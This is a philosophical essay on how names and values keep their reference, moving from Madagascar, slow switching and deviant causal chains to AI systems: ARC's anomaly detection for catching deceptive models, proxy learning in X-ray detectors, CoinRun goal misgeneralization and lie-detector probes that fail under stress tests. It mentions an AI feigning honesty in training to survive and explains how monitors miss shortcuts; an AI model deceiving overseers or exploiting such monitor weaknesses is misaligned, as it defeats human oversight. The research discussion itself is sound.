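Michaelson rejects the second premise of the objection. The causal theory requires a chain back to a naming, but the namer need not know that he is naming anything. Nothing in Dias's head distinguishes an accidental naming from a mere slip, since in both cases he intends to use an old name, so Michaelson looks at what happens afterwards. An utterance was a naming of a thing if it turns out to be the first significant step towards a practice in which people routinely use the name to think and act together about that thing, and a slip if nobody takes it up.

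Michaelson calls the view Futurism, and he defends it by treating utterances as events. Many events have features that depend on what happens later. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" could count as the first scat only because a style of singing followed. Calling the Brexit referendum could be a great blunder only because of how the vote went. He argues that what a use of a name refers to can likewise depend partly on later events.

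On this view, either Polo or Dias could be the one who named the island. The long run of maps that Polo's book produced supports Polo. But Dias had the island in front of him, and if the wind had blown him another way, a different island might now be called Madagascar. Michaelson favours Dias because he doubts that a name can refer to a thing before anyone can think about it. Dias need not have dropped the old practice to start the new one. In Michaelson's preferred version, a confused speaker can take part in both at once, so his remark refers to the mainland relative to one practice and to the island relative to the other.

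This is attractive as an account of names, and it does away with the weights. Pelczar and Rainsbury also try to do without them. On their account, a name refers in each context to whatever was named in the most prominent of the namings "in force" there, so the name shifts when a later naming becomes more prominent. Galanakis (2008) argues in *Dubbings-in-trouble* that this is circular, since a naming counts as in force only if someone could use the name in that context to refer to the thing named, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Futurism avoids that circle, because a historian can observe a practice of coordinating on an island without first settling what the word refers to.

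But Futurism is a poor persistence rule for values, because the valuer often helps decide whether a practice catches on. An agent that began pursuing the wrong thing by mistake could make it the right thing by carrying on until the practice was established. Its early mistakes would then count, in retrospect, as the founding of its value, though they would have been errors if it had noticed and stopped. This is acceptable for words, because what matters most there is that speakers understand one another. But it would be strange to tell someone who has just found out that she has been looking after the wrong grave that it could become the right one if she carries on.

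### A fund for the people of Madagascar

Suppose that in 1310 a Venetian widow, Caterina, hears Polo's chapter read aloud. She takes a liking to the people it describes, who eat camels and are governed by four elders, and leaves money in trust for "the people of Madagascar". Suppose too that Pelliot was right that the people Polo described lived in Mogadishu. For three centuries the trustees find no way to deliver the money. Around 1600, relying on Mercator's map, they send it to the island, where it has paid for schools ever since. Now a trustee reads Pelliot. Whom should the fund serve?

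The theories largely agree here. In 1310 no one in Europe had applied the name to the real island, so there were no groundings in the island to count, and the dominant source of what Caterina had heard was Mogadishu. On Michaelson's account, too, her use belonged to the practice of her own time. All these accounts allow the name to shift later, but on none of them does later sailors' use affect what she meant. Her pledge was to the people of Mogadishu, unless she had a different kind of wish, one about whoever fitted Polo's description.

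By 1700 the trustees themselves certainly meant the island when they said "Madagascar", and by then they probably cared about its people too. Their value therefore differed from Caterina's. The shift in the word's meaning explains how they came to mistake one value for the other, but it does not entitle them to replace hers with theirs. If they hold the money on her behalf, they owe it to Mogadishu. The islanders may well have a claim by now, but it comes from four centuries of schools that they have come to rely on, not from the wording of the deed.

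Partial reference might have been the right account of the word "Madagascar" for the trustees of 1550, who could read Ramusio alongside an old map. If so, by Field's test, their sentence "We have helped the people of Madagascar" would have been true only if they had helped both peoples, and neither true nor false if they had helped just one. Awkwardly, a trustee who wanted to be sure of keeping the promise would have had to pay to help both.

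What Caterina meant does not depend on whether anyone notices the shift. But noticing affects whom we can blame, since the trustees of 1600 acted in good faith on the best map they had, and it can affect what a name refers to. A friend who corrects the man watching Jones rake leaves stops a shift before it begins. If someone had told Ramusio in time that Polo's elephants came from Mogadishu, the island might have kept its saint's name. People who read Pelliot today still call the island Madagascar. Names shift partly because people catch the error too late. If values followed the same rule, being slow to check would release the trustees from their promise to Mogadishu.

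### Moved in the night

Caterina and her trustees are different people, so it is easy to say they had different values. Tyler Burge's paper *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) raised the problem within a single life. Suppose someone unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth and stays. Her early remarks about "water" are still about H₂O and are false of the liquid in front of her. After long enough, most philosophers agree, her word refers to XYZ, though she could not have noticed any change. Michaelson tells a version with a hermit, Olop, who is carried in his sleep from Madagascar to a duplicate of it on Twin Earth. This gradual change, often called slow switching, is awkward for Futurism. Dias's first remark on seeing the island could start a new practice, so Olop's first remark on waking should too, yet it seems to take him years to stop talking about the old Madagascar. This is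 the main reason Michaelson gives for letting one remark belong to two practices.

A love can go through the same change. Elena has a ten-year-old daughter, Anna. One night Elena is moved to a duplicate world, where a duplicate Anna has just lost a duplicate mother. Elena notices nothing, and in time she hears jokes that her own Anna never made. If she had seen Anna every day for ten years, and the name "Anna" shifts once most of her encounters are with the duplicate, the shift takes ten years. With a threshold of nine-tenths it takes ninety years, so the name would probably still refer partly to each girl when Elena died. The shift took nine days for the swapped Jack, which may be why his case seems easy and hers does not.

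Suppose that Elena learns the truth after thirty years. If her love for Anna follows the majority of her contacts, it is now for the duplicate and no longer for the woman on Earth who lost her mother at ten. Elena would hardly accept that. She would want to know what had become of her daughter, because she had never stopped loving her. She would also reject the first-naming verdict that she felt nothing for the woman she had raised through adolescence, and would surely say that she had two daughters.

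A name has trouble gaining a second referent while keeping its first. Noonan's argument against Evans relied on the fact that users of a name can't react in incompatible ways at once, and if two people turn out to have shared one name, speakers need to know which of them a remark is about. But loving one daughter doesn't conflict with loving another, so a value can acquire a second object and keep the first, whereas reference has to shift, divide or stay put. A rule that follows the drift picks out a real new attachment but mistakenly treats it as the end of the old one. The attitude survives, and so, more or less, does the name, but the rule leaves out Anna, the person the attitude was about.

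Someone who values a substance may not want their concept to shift to a different one at all. Suppose the diamond maker's concept refers to whatever makes up most of its stock, and somebody slowly replaces the stones with convincing glass. Once there are 41 pieces of glass and 40 diamonds, the concept refers to glass, so whoever fills the shelves can change the agent's goal without altering the agent itself. Going only by the earliest sample would prevent this, but the whole goal would then depend on whether the engineers happened to start with a real diamond.

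Putnam's glass of gin suggests a middle position, since pointing at it by mistake does nothing to define "water". One could count a later episode only if the thing in it really was the same kind as most of what came before. Glass would then never count as diamond, however much of it there was, and a single fake among the early stones would make no difference. The schools on the island would not have turned Caterina's pledge into a pledge to the islanders. But the same condition excludes everything Jack's mother did after the swap, since each time she picked him up she took him for the baby she had named.

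## When does a causal chain connect a concept to the wrong thing?

A concept can fit its cause exactly and still have come from it by accident. The causal rule includes the words "in the right way" to exclude such accidents, but nobody has managed to say exactly what they mean. Philosophers met the same problem with action and perception. They call a causal chain deviant when it connects the right kind of cause to the right kind of effect in the wrong way.

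### The nephew and the climber

On the causal theory of action, people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires cause what they do and also make sense of it. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who wants to kill his rich uncle. The wish agitates him so much that he drives wildly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His desire caused the death he wanted, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. In 1973 Donald Davidson described a case in which the bodily movement itself is accidental. A climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen.

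Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, also discusses a case of Daniel Bennett's. A gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired on purpose, whereas the climber did nothing on purpose.

One obvious repair is to require that events go as planned. Keil answers that they never go exactly as planned, because a plan leaves out nearly every detail. A footballer who shoots hard at the goal has scored intentionally even if the goalkeeper's touch slightly bends the ball's path. Myles Brand proposed that nothing may come between the mental cause and the start of the movement. This rules out the climber's nerves, but Keil objects that it also rules out many ordinary actions in which something comes between the two. Other philosophers leave it to neurophysiologists to say which causal route is normal.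 But somebody would first have to tell the neurophysiologists which cases are deviant, since the laws of nature hold equally in all of them. Keil compares deviant cases to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them.

Davidson added the phrase "in the right way" and despaired of spelling out what that way was. A complete list of conditions would amount to a strict law connecting states of mind with actions, and he thought there were no such laws.

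### Seeing by accident

In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) asked what it takes to see a clock on a shelf. It has to look to the viewer as if there is a clock there, and there has to be one. That isn't enough, because an expert might be producing the impression by stimulating the viewer's cortex, in which case it would continue if somebody took the clock away. So the clock must help to cause the impression. But the sun and the viewer's own eyes also help to cause it, and he doesn't see them.

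H. H. Price had suggested counting only causes that affect some of a person's visual impressions but not all of them, which rules out the sun. Grice replied by imagining a dark night on which a separate torch lights each of several objects. Changing one torch changes how one object looks, but the torch may be hidden from the viewer. Grice himself suggested pointing to examples. A person sees an object if it contributes to his impression in whatever way his hand does when he looks at his hand in good light. The concept of seeing then leaves a blank for specialists to fill in, much as "water" did before chemistry.

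Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, argued that seeing doesn't require the ordinary process of human sight. He imagined being blind, with electrodes in his brain that produce the experience of a certain landscape whenever a light meter on his head registers enough light. By chance he is facing just such a landscape on a bright day. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he does not see it. If the light meter were replaced by a television camera and a computer that turned any scene into a matching experience, he would see. That mechanism would be just as strange, so strangeness can't explain why he doesn't see with the light meter. The mechanism doesn't have to work often either, since a prosthetic eye with a loose wire gives sight whenever the wire touches its contact, even if that happens only once.

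What the light meter lacks is the right kind of dependence. Let *E*(*s*) be the experience that scene *s* would cause. Lewis requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that:

1. *E*(*s*) closely matches *s* for every scene *s* in the class.
2. *E*(*s*) differs from *E*(*t*) whenever *s* and *t* belong to different subclasses.

The camera meets both conditions, but the light meter meets neither, since it would produce the same landscape in front of a sunlit car park. Lewis accepts that the conditions are matters of degree, because a class can be larger or smaller and a match closer or looser, so some cases will be borderline.

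The same idea works for action. Peacocke (1979) developed it in *Holistic Explanation* under the name of differential explanation. As Keil describes the approach, the behaviour must be something that would have differed correspondingly if the intention had differed. The climber fails this test because his hands would have loosened just the same if he had wanted to lower the other man gently to a ledge and that thought had unnerved him.

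### An aardvark called Napoleon

A causal chain can also connect a name to the wrong thing. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. If his friends pick up the name from him, their use of it traces back to the emperor but refers to the aardvark, because the owner didn't meet Kripke's condition that a learner must intend to keep the reference.

Suppose someone names a pet aardvark Napoleon, after the emperor, and a friend who has never met the aardvark grows fond of him through letters. If the causal rule traced the name back to the emperor and ignored that the owner had given it to a new bearer, the friend's affection would be for Bonaparte.

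A learner may intend to use a name as the speaker does and still not refer to the same person. In another of Kripke's cases, a teacher tells a class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle. He has no particular man in mind and uses the first name that occurs to him, which is his next-door neighbour's. The pupils intend to use the name as he does. Kripke doubts that they now have a false belief about the neighbour, though he says he isn't sure.

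### Four doubtful histories

Deviant chains can produce the concepts under which people value things. Three of the following four cases involve something like a forgery, and the fourth is a check that a test doesn't exclude too much.

Willem is a schoolteacher in Rotterdam who has never seen a Vermeer. In 1938 he sees *The Supper at Emmaus*, which the city's museum has just acquired as a Vermeer, and from then on he loves Vermeer more than any other painter. Han van Meegeren painted the picture, having studied Vermeer closely in order to forge his work. Vermeer is therefore one cause of Willem's love.

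Agnes treasures the memory of a nurse who sang to her through a fever when she was four. A nurse called Rosa did exactly that, but Agnes forgot it completely. Last year Rosa wrote to a hypnotist to recommend Agnes for an experiment, without mentioning the fever. The hypnotist made up a memory for Agnes by drawing slips of paper from a hat, and the words on them happened to be "nurse", "fever" and "singing".

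Yusuf's grandfather Karim died before Yusuf was born. An aunt pasted a photograph into the family album and wrote "Karim" under it, but the man pictured is Selim, Karim's business partner. Yusuf grew up looking at the photograph and loves the man in it as his grandfather.

Lina, blind from birth, receives a prosthetic eye. The first thing she sees with it is the cherry tree across the road, and she comes to love the tree.

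A causal rule that ignored the route could assign Willem's love to Vermeer, Agnes's to Rosa, Yusuf's to Selim and Lina's to the tree. Only Lina's is clearly right. The rule would also have no reason to choose Vermeer over van Meegeren, or Rosa over the hypnotist, except that Rosa fits the memory, and fit is the description rule's test. If Agnes found Rosa and thanked her, Rosa would deserve the thanks only by luck, because Agnes's fondness had no more to do with her than with any other nurse who had once sung to a sick child.

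### Intention, sensitivity and function

Kripke's condition applies when one person takes over a word from another. Willem takes "Vermeer" from the museum's label and uses it to mean whomever the curators mean, so he meets the condition. But the condition concerns only the name, so he would have met it even if the frame had been empty. Yusuf takes "Karim" from the caption and uses it to mean his grandfather, so he does not refer to Selim. The condition doesn't apply to Agnes and Lina, because each formed her concept from what she seemed to remember or see, not from anyone's earlier use of a word.

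Lewis's sensitivity test applies to these cases and gives different results. If the tree had been a pine, Lina would have seen a pine, so her case passes. If Rosa had told stories all night instead of singing, the slips in the hat would have been the same, so that case fails. Willem's case passes in part. If Vermeer had painted in another style, van Meegeren would have had to forge that style, but he also shaped the picture to suit the critics' theory that the young Vermeer had learned from Caravaggio. Yusuf's case is awkward because his concept varies with Selim. If Selim had had a thin face and a moustache, Yusuf would have loved a thin face with a moustache. The test identifies the person in the photograph, who may not be the person Yusuf loves.

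If Rosa's letter had described the night of the fever and the hypnotist had copied it faithfully, Agnes would pass as well, even though her memory would still be implanted. That may be the right result. She wouldn't remember Rosa, but she would have a reliable report of her, and people love great-grandmothers they know only through such reports.

Lewis's hardest case causes more trouble for values. A censor is ready to give someone a particular visual experience, whatever is in front of him. The scene happens to produce that experience through a healthy eye, so the censor does nothing. Lewis concludes that the person doesn't see, because he can't tell one scene from another. *Censored Vision*, a reply to Lewis, distinguishes the visual mechanism from the censor's interference, which can stop the experience from depending on the scene without being part of that mechanism.

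Suppose a farmer is determined that his daughter will love the farm, and has a hypnotist on call in case she doesn't. She loves it from the start for its orchard and river, so he never calls the hypnotist. She would have loved the farm whatever it was like, so her love fails the test of sensitivity. But it would be absurd to conclude that she doesn't love the farm, since the hypnotist played no part in why she does.

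A test of proper function checks whether each part of the chain did what it is for, in the sense teleosemantic theories use. Museum labels exist to name the painter, and Willem's label named the wrong one. Memory is for preserving what happened, but Agnes's memory was drawn from a hat. The camera that photographed Selim did its job, but the caption didn't. Lina's device did what its designers built it to do. The test's results match what most people would say about the four cases, and the farmer's daughter passes too.

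A thing can serve several purposes, which is a problem for the test. Van Meegeren made his picture so that people would take it for a Vermeer and love it as one, so judged by his purpose, the chain worked as it should. The test gives the right result for Willem only if the curators' purpose counts and the forger's doesn't. If designers' purposes don't count, and functions come only from natural selection and learning, Lina's electrodes have no function on the day she first sees the tree.

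### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a test for AI systems that examines the causal route directly. It returns to the diamond in a vault and the model that predicts what the cameras will show. Researchers first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They then look inside the model for an explanation of why it predicts that appearance, which is roughly that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

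A robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture would stay the same, but only because the robber had matched it well. The explanation would differ from the normal one even if the fake were identical to the diamond atom for atom. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances can't shift its atoms, but here a very large disturbance happened to restore the same pattern. The centre hopes to catch deceptive AI systems in the same way, such as one that was honest in training only in order to survive.

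In the simplest version, an appearance has *n* separate reasons, which occur in the collected cases with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The researchers choose a small number *ε* that is larger than the share of bad cases they may have let in by mistake. A set of reasons is plausibly good if its probabilities add up to at least 1 − *ε*. A new case is suspect if at least one plausibly good set leaves out its reason.

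To apply this to people like Willem, suppose, with invented figures, that 97 per cent of those who love a certain old master were won over by his own pictures, 2.5 per cent by his pupils' pictures and 0.5 per cent by forgeries. If *ε* is 1 per cent, a plausibly good set has to cover 99 per cent. His own pictures and his pupils' together cover 99.5 per cent, so a love that began with a forgery is suspect. No set reaches 99 per cent without the pupils' pictures, so a love that began with one of those is not suspect. If *ε* is 5 per cent, his own pictures are enough, and a love that began with a pupil's picture becomes suspect too. Whether a pupil's picture is a right way to come to love the master therefore depends on *ε*, and nobody can choose *ε* sensibly without some idea of which ways are wrong.

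Agnes and Yusuf fail this test, because fond memories don't normally come out of hats and captions normally name the sitter. Unfortunately, Lina may fail too, because if all the collected cases involve natural eyes, hers is a new way of coming to love a tree. This is Lewis's objection to requiring the standard process, and the Alignment Research Center found the same fault in its own proposal. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the collected cases, a clever new defence against a thief would look as abnormal as tampering with the cameras.

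As a remedy, the centre proposes looking for a common cause of two signals, as with the glider. Here the signals are the camera's picture and the reading of a pressure plate under the diamond. The safe diamond causes both when nobody comes or the defence works, but not when a robber tampers with both instruments. Lina can cross the road and feel the bark, and what she sees and touches both lead back to the tree. Yusuf's photograph leads to Selim, but his mother's stories lead to Karim. This mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not which man he loves.

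The idea has made only partial progress in practice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports tests of detectors on language models that had learned both a normal and an anomalous way of behaving. The researchers trained the detectors on easy, correctly labelled cases. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to run the centre that year, still expects explanations to help define an AI's training target in terms of the causes of what people observe. But he writes that the centre hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding the explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it.

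| Chain | Intention to keep the reference | Sensitivity | Proper function | Normal reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermeer → forgery → Willem | Passes, by the name alone | Passes in part | Fails | Fails |
| Rosa → slips in a hat → Agnes | Does not apply | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Selim → wrong caption → Yusuf | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Tree → prosthetic eye → Lina | Does not apply | Passes | Passes, if designers' purposes count | Fails, unless other evidence also leads to the tree |

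### Where the standard comes from

None of the four tests relies on the causal facts alone. Kripke acknowledges that his condition takes the notion of intending the same reference as given. The test of function needs someone to choose among purposes, and the test of the normal reason needs someone to sort the good cases from the bad.

Sensitivity looks purely causal, but Lewis's first condition requires the experience to match the scene. He explains matching by what an experience is about, roughly the belief it would produce in almost anyone who had it. This works for sight because people already agree on what it is to seem to see a tree. But when we are asking what a concept is about, we have no agreed content for the cause to match. Yusuf's concept matches Selim if it is a concept of the man in the photograph, but not if it is a concept of Yusuf's grandfather.

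Keil thinks that for action the agent sets the standard, and only after the event. The gunman says he didn't mean to do it like that, but nothing in his plan excluded the pigs, because he had never thought of them. Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert doesn't say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Real events fill the gaps in a plan, and only then can the agent say whether what happened was what he meant.

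To keep the agent from saying whatever suits him, Keil borrows a check from Christoph Lumer, which is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would have, and the gunman presumably wouldn't. Keil adds that the agent's state of mind had already determined the answer before the shot, although nobody had asked him.

The check carries over to values fairly well. Willem would not have come to love Vermeer in front of that picture if he had known who painted it. Lina would have loved the tree even if someone had explained the electrodes to her first. For Yusuf, the answer depends on something about him. Suppose he has a twin, Idris, who grew up with the same album, caption and stories, and that they both learn of the mistake at forty. Yusuf says that he always loved his grandfather and was wrong about his face. Idris says that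 he loved the man with that face, and goes to look for Selim's family. Their concepts had the same causes and the same route, so a test that examines only the route can't be right about both brothers. If Keil is right, the brothers already differed before they learned of the mistake, but the difference was in what each was disposed to call a mistake.

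## What does a trained detector's concept stand for when a proxy drove its training?

A trained detector, a program that has learned from examples to sort cases into kinds, can't say what it was wrong about, as Yusuf and Idris each could at forty. It turns an image or a list of figures into a score, and nothing in it marks any earlier score as a mistake. If the score stands for something, that must be because of the detector's history or the people who use it. But the history has two parts, which can trace back to different things.

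### One detector, two histories

Teresa, a radiologist, wants a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. She labels 1,000 old X-rays, half of them from patients who had pneumonia, as "pneumonia" or "clear". An engineer feeds the images to a neural network, which uses many adjustable weights to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each. The scores are useless at first. A scoring function measures how far they are from Teresa's labels, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to bring them closer. After many rounds, the scores agree with most of the labels.

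Most of the pneumonia patients were in a city hospital, where technicians lay a small metal letter on the patient's shoulder to show which side is which. Most of the healthy people went to a clinic that doesn't use the letters. The labels and the scores then have different causes:

pneumonia → cloudy patches in the lungs → Teresa's judgement → label

city hospital → metal letter → bright pixels near the shoulder → high score

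The letter is a proxy, a feature that accompanied the intended target in training but is distinct from it. Pneumonia is one of the causes of the weights, because training fitted them to Teresa's labels, and she would have written different labels if different patients had been ill. But the weights respond mainly to the letter.

Under the causal rule, what a concept refers to depends on whose concept it is. Teresa learned hers from teachers and patients, so it refers to pneumonia however the technicians use their letters. What the detector's concept refers to depends on whether it borrowed hers or grounded one of its own. If it borrowed the concept through her labels, its score stands for pneumonia. But Kripke requires a borrower to intend to keep the reference, and the network has no such intention. If training was instead a long series of groundings, the network was in contact with the images,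 and it picked out the letter in them.

Suppose the engineer then builds an agent that wants as little pneumonia in the city as possible, and gives it the detector's score as its concept of pneumonia. The agent can do very well by that concept by collecting the metal letters, even though this does nothing to reduce pneumonia as Teresa understands it.

### Why the weights settle on the letter

Suppose the letter agrees with Teresa's label on 95 per cent of the training X-rays. The cloudy patches are harder to make out, and the best reading of them agrees with her label on 85 per cent. A network that could use only one of the two would make 50 errors per 1,000 X-rays with the letter and 150 with the patches, so training would favour the letter.

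A network that can use both the letter and the patch still classifies by the letter. A letter multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a visible patch multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If errors in the two cues are independent, an X-ray with both has odds of about 108 to 1, a probability of 99 per cent. With a letter and no visible patch, the odds are 19/5.7, or about 3.4 to 1, which is 77 per cent. With a patch and no letter, the probability is 23 per cent. If the engineer counts any score above one half as pneumonia, the network reports pneumonia exactly when there is a letter, and the patch affects only how far the score is from one half.

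Now a hospital buys the detector, and half its patients, sick and healthy alike, wear a letter. The detector is right half the time there, though someone reading only the lungs would be right 85 per cent of the time. Its scores are still slightly informative, because the patches push them up or down. A randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 67 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Researchers call this figure the AUC, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking.

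Adding more X-rays from the same two places wouldn't help Teresa, because the letter would still agree with the labels. She could add X-rays from a place where the letter is unrelated to the labels, but it would take 286 of them to bring the letter's overall agreement below 85 per cent.

### Two kinds of X-ray detector

Real detectors have failed in a similar way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. A detector trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored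 the image and gave each X-ray its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on Mount Sinai and the NIH combined. The detector scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When 5 per cent of patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the detector had an AUC of 0.739 on new cases from those hospitals and 0.732 on cases from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in training, the clearly better the detector did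 on new cases from the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana.

The metal letters helped a network recognise the hospital, but it didn't need them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with 95 per cent certainty. The proxy may therefore have been a mixture of exposure, image compression and posture that has no name, and the builders of an agent that pursued it could hardly describe its goal.

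DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a worse case. Many published COVID-19 detectors had learned from positive X-rays all from one source and negative ones all from another. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a training set, with positives from an online collection, much of it cropped from journal articles, and negatives from the NIH. Detectors trained on it did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of that performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

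They then swapped the side markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The detector's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative's odds by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 control swaps, which used random patches of the same size, had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised its score.

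Some shortcuts also worked in the new hospitals. Patients were positioned differently in the positive and negative X-rays in both the American and the Spanish data, so a detector that relied on positioning would pass part of a test in a new country. Success in a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found the disease.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same thing happens to systems that act, not just to detectors that sort cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still jumped the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

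The coin caused every reward the agent received, so if the agent's goal is about whatever caused its rewards, the goal was always about coins and the agent pursues it very badly. If the goal is instead about whatever steers the agent, then its goal is to be on the right, and it nearly always gets there.

The second reading still leaves two candidates, because the agent has two parts. The actor chooses moves, and the critic guides the actor's training by estimating future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's values for 950 game images. The values were high near the end of a level and highest when the character stood at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. The actor had learned to go right and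 the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to target the coin.

The choice of proxy may not follow any rule people would expect. In another of their games, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in the training mazes favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned.

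### Anchoring a credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt Kripke's theory to explain what gives the output of such a system any meaning. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that classifies mortgage applicants for a bank as high risk or not. Nobody pointed at high risk in front of SmartCredit, and it has no intention to use a term as others do. Cappelen and Dever argue that pointing and such intentions are details of how humans name things, which a more general theory should leave out. They call whatever first ties an output to a property "anchoring", which includes the naming, or "baptism", in Kripke's account. In their view, SmartCredit's output is anchored to high risk because programmers labelled its training cases as high or low risk and the scoring function rewarded it for matching the labels.

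Cappelen and Dever show the problems that the details raise with a programmer called Pat. Among thousands of old bank records, Pat labels three people "high risk" who in fact repaid their loans. Pat also invents some extra applicants, and there is no fact about whether they would repay a loan. One rule anchors the output to the property that all the cases with a given label share, and another to the property that the labeller intended the label to indicate. Both rules can also be tried on the COVID-19 detectors.

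| Training cases | Property the cases share | Property the labeller intended |
|---|---|---|
| Three people wrongly labelled | High risk, or being one of those three | High risk |
| Applicants whom Pat invented | Being someone Pat thinks would be high risk | High risk |
| COVID-19 X-rays that all come from one source | A tie between the disease and the source | The disease |

Appealing to the labeller's intention gives the more sensible answer in every row, but it does so by assigning the detector the labeller's concept, whatever went on inside the network. It also assumes that somebody had an intention about each case. In the data from Zech and colleagues, people read 405 of Mount Sinai's written X-ray reports, and a program trained on these labelled all the others. The program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the positive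 cases share something closer to "a radiologist thought of pneumonia" than to pneumonia.

The scoring function matters too. Suppose SmartCredit gives a probability of only 0.01, or only 0.001, that a certain applicant is high risk, and the applicant is high risk. The Brier score adds up the squared errors, so the penalties are

(1 − 0.01)² + (0 − 0.99)² = 1.9602 and (1 − 0.001)² + (0 − 0.999)² = 1.996002.

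The second penalty is less than 2 per cent larger. With log loss in base 10, the penalties are −log 0.01 = 2 and −log 0.001 = 3, so the second is 50 per cent larger. Training with log loss therefore pushes much harder against confident mistakes.

Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes such mistakes mainly about people who speculate in bitcoin. Suppose the output is anchored to the simplest property that reliably gets a low penalty. Under the Brier score this might be "high risk", and under log loss "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a speculator". In Teresa's case, the output could then be anchored to the letter rather than to pneumonia, since the letter is far simpler and its penalty is already low. The same trade-off between simplicity and exceptions caused trouble in the case of the strawberry on the pedestal.

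Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing whichever of these rules gives the system's users the most knowledge. The choice then depends on how many speculators live in the area and whether the bank lends to them. This is reasonable for a credit score, which exists to inform a bank, but much less reasonable for a value, because what an agent cares about would then change with what other people found it useful to learn from the agent. An agent that fights pneumonia would hardly come to care about metal letters because Teresa's colleagues wanted to count them.

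### Three ways for a cancer detector to drift

A detector can also go on learning after its users start to rely on it. Cappelen and Dever describe one that learns to find early cancers from labelled cases and then looks for further patterns in new patients, adjusting its own categories. After some years, it disagrees with many of its original labels. There are three ways in which this might have happened:

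- The detector has become better at finding cancer than the people who trained it, and the old labels were wrong.
- "Cancer" was a confused category that lumped together different diseases, and the detector has moved to a medically sounder one.
- The adjustments have gone astray, and the detector now responds to some collection of blood values that has no medical interest.

In the first case, almost anyone would still call the output a verdict about cancer. In the third, people could say either that it is about cancer and usually wrong, or that it is no longer about cancer. The program's internals need not settle the question, because the same adjustment procedure ran in all three cases. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that such questions often have no answer in advance and that later speakers will decide them.

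Reference shift raised the same problem for names, and the problem is again worse for values. Suppose a foundation uses the detector to decide which research to fund, because its founder's mother died of cancer. In the second case, the founder might be glad to follow the detector to the better category, since it would explain what killed her mother. In the third, she would think the money had been misspent.

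In all three cases, the detector was initially about cancer. Teresa's detector, however, followed a proxy from the start, so it has no original meaning to drift from unless her labels gave it one.

### Probes for lying

Researchers are trying to build detectors for lies told by language models, which are programs trained on text to write answers to questions. One such detector, a linear probe, takes the numbers a model computes internally while answering, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. The weights come from labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers, so a probe can learn proxies as easily as an X-ray detector can.

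Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models. In half of the answers, the model spoke as an ordinary assistant. In the other half, it played a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and said false things. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Most probes did well at first, but all the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same instruction, several probes did worse than guessing.

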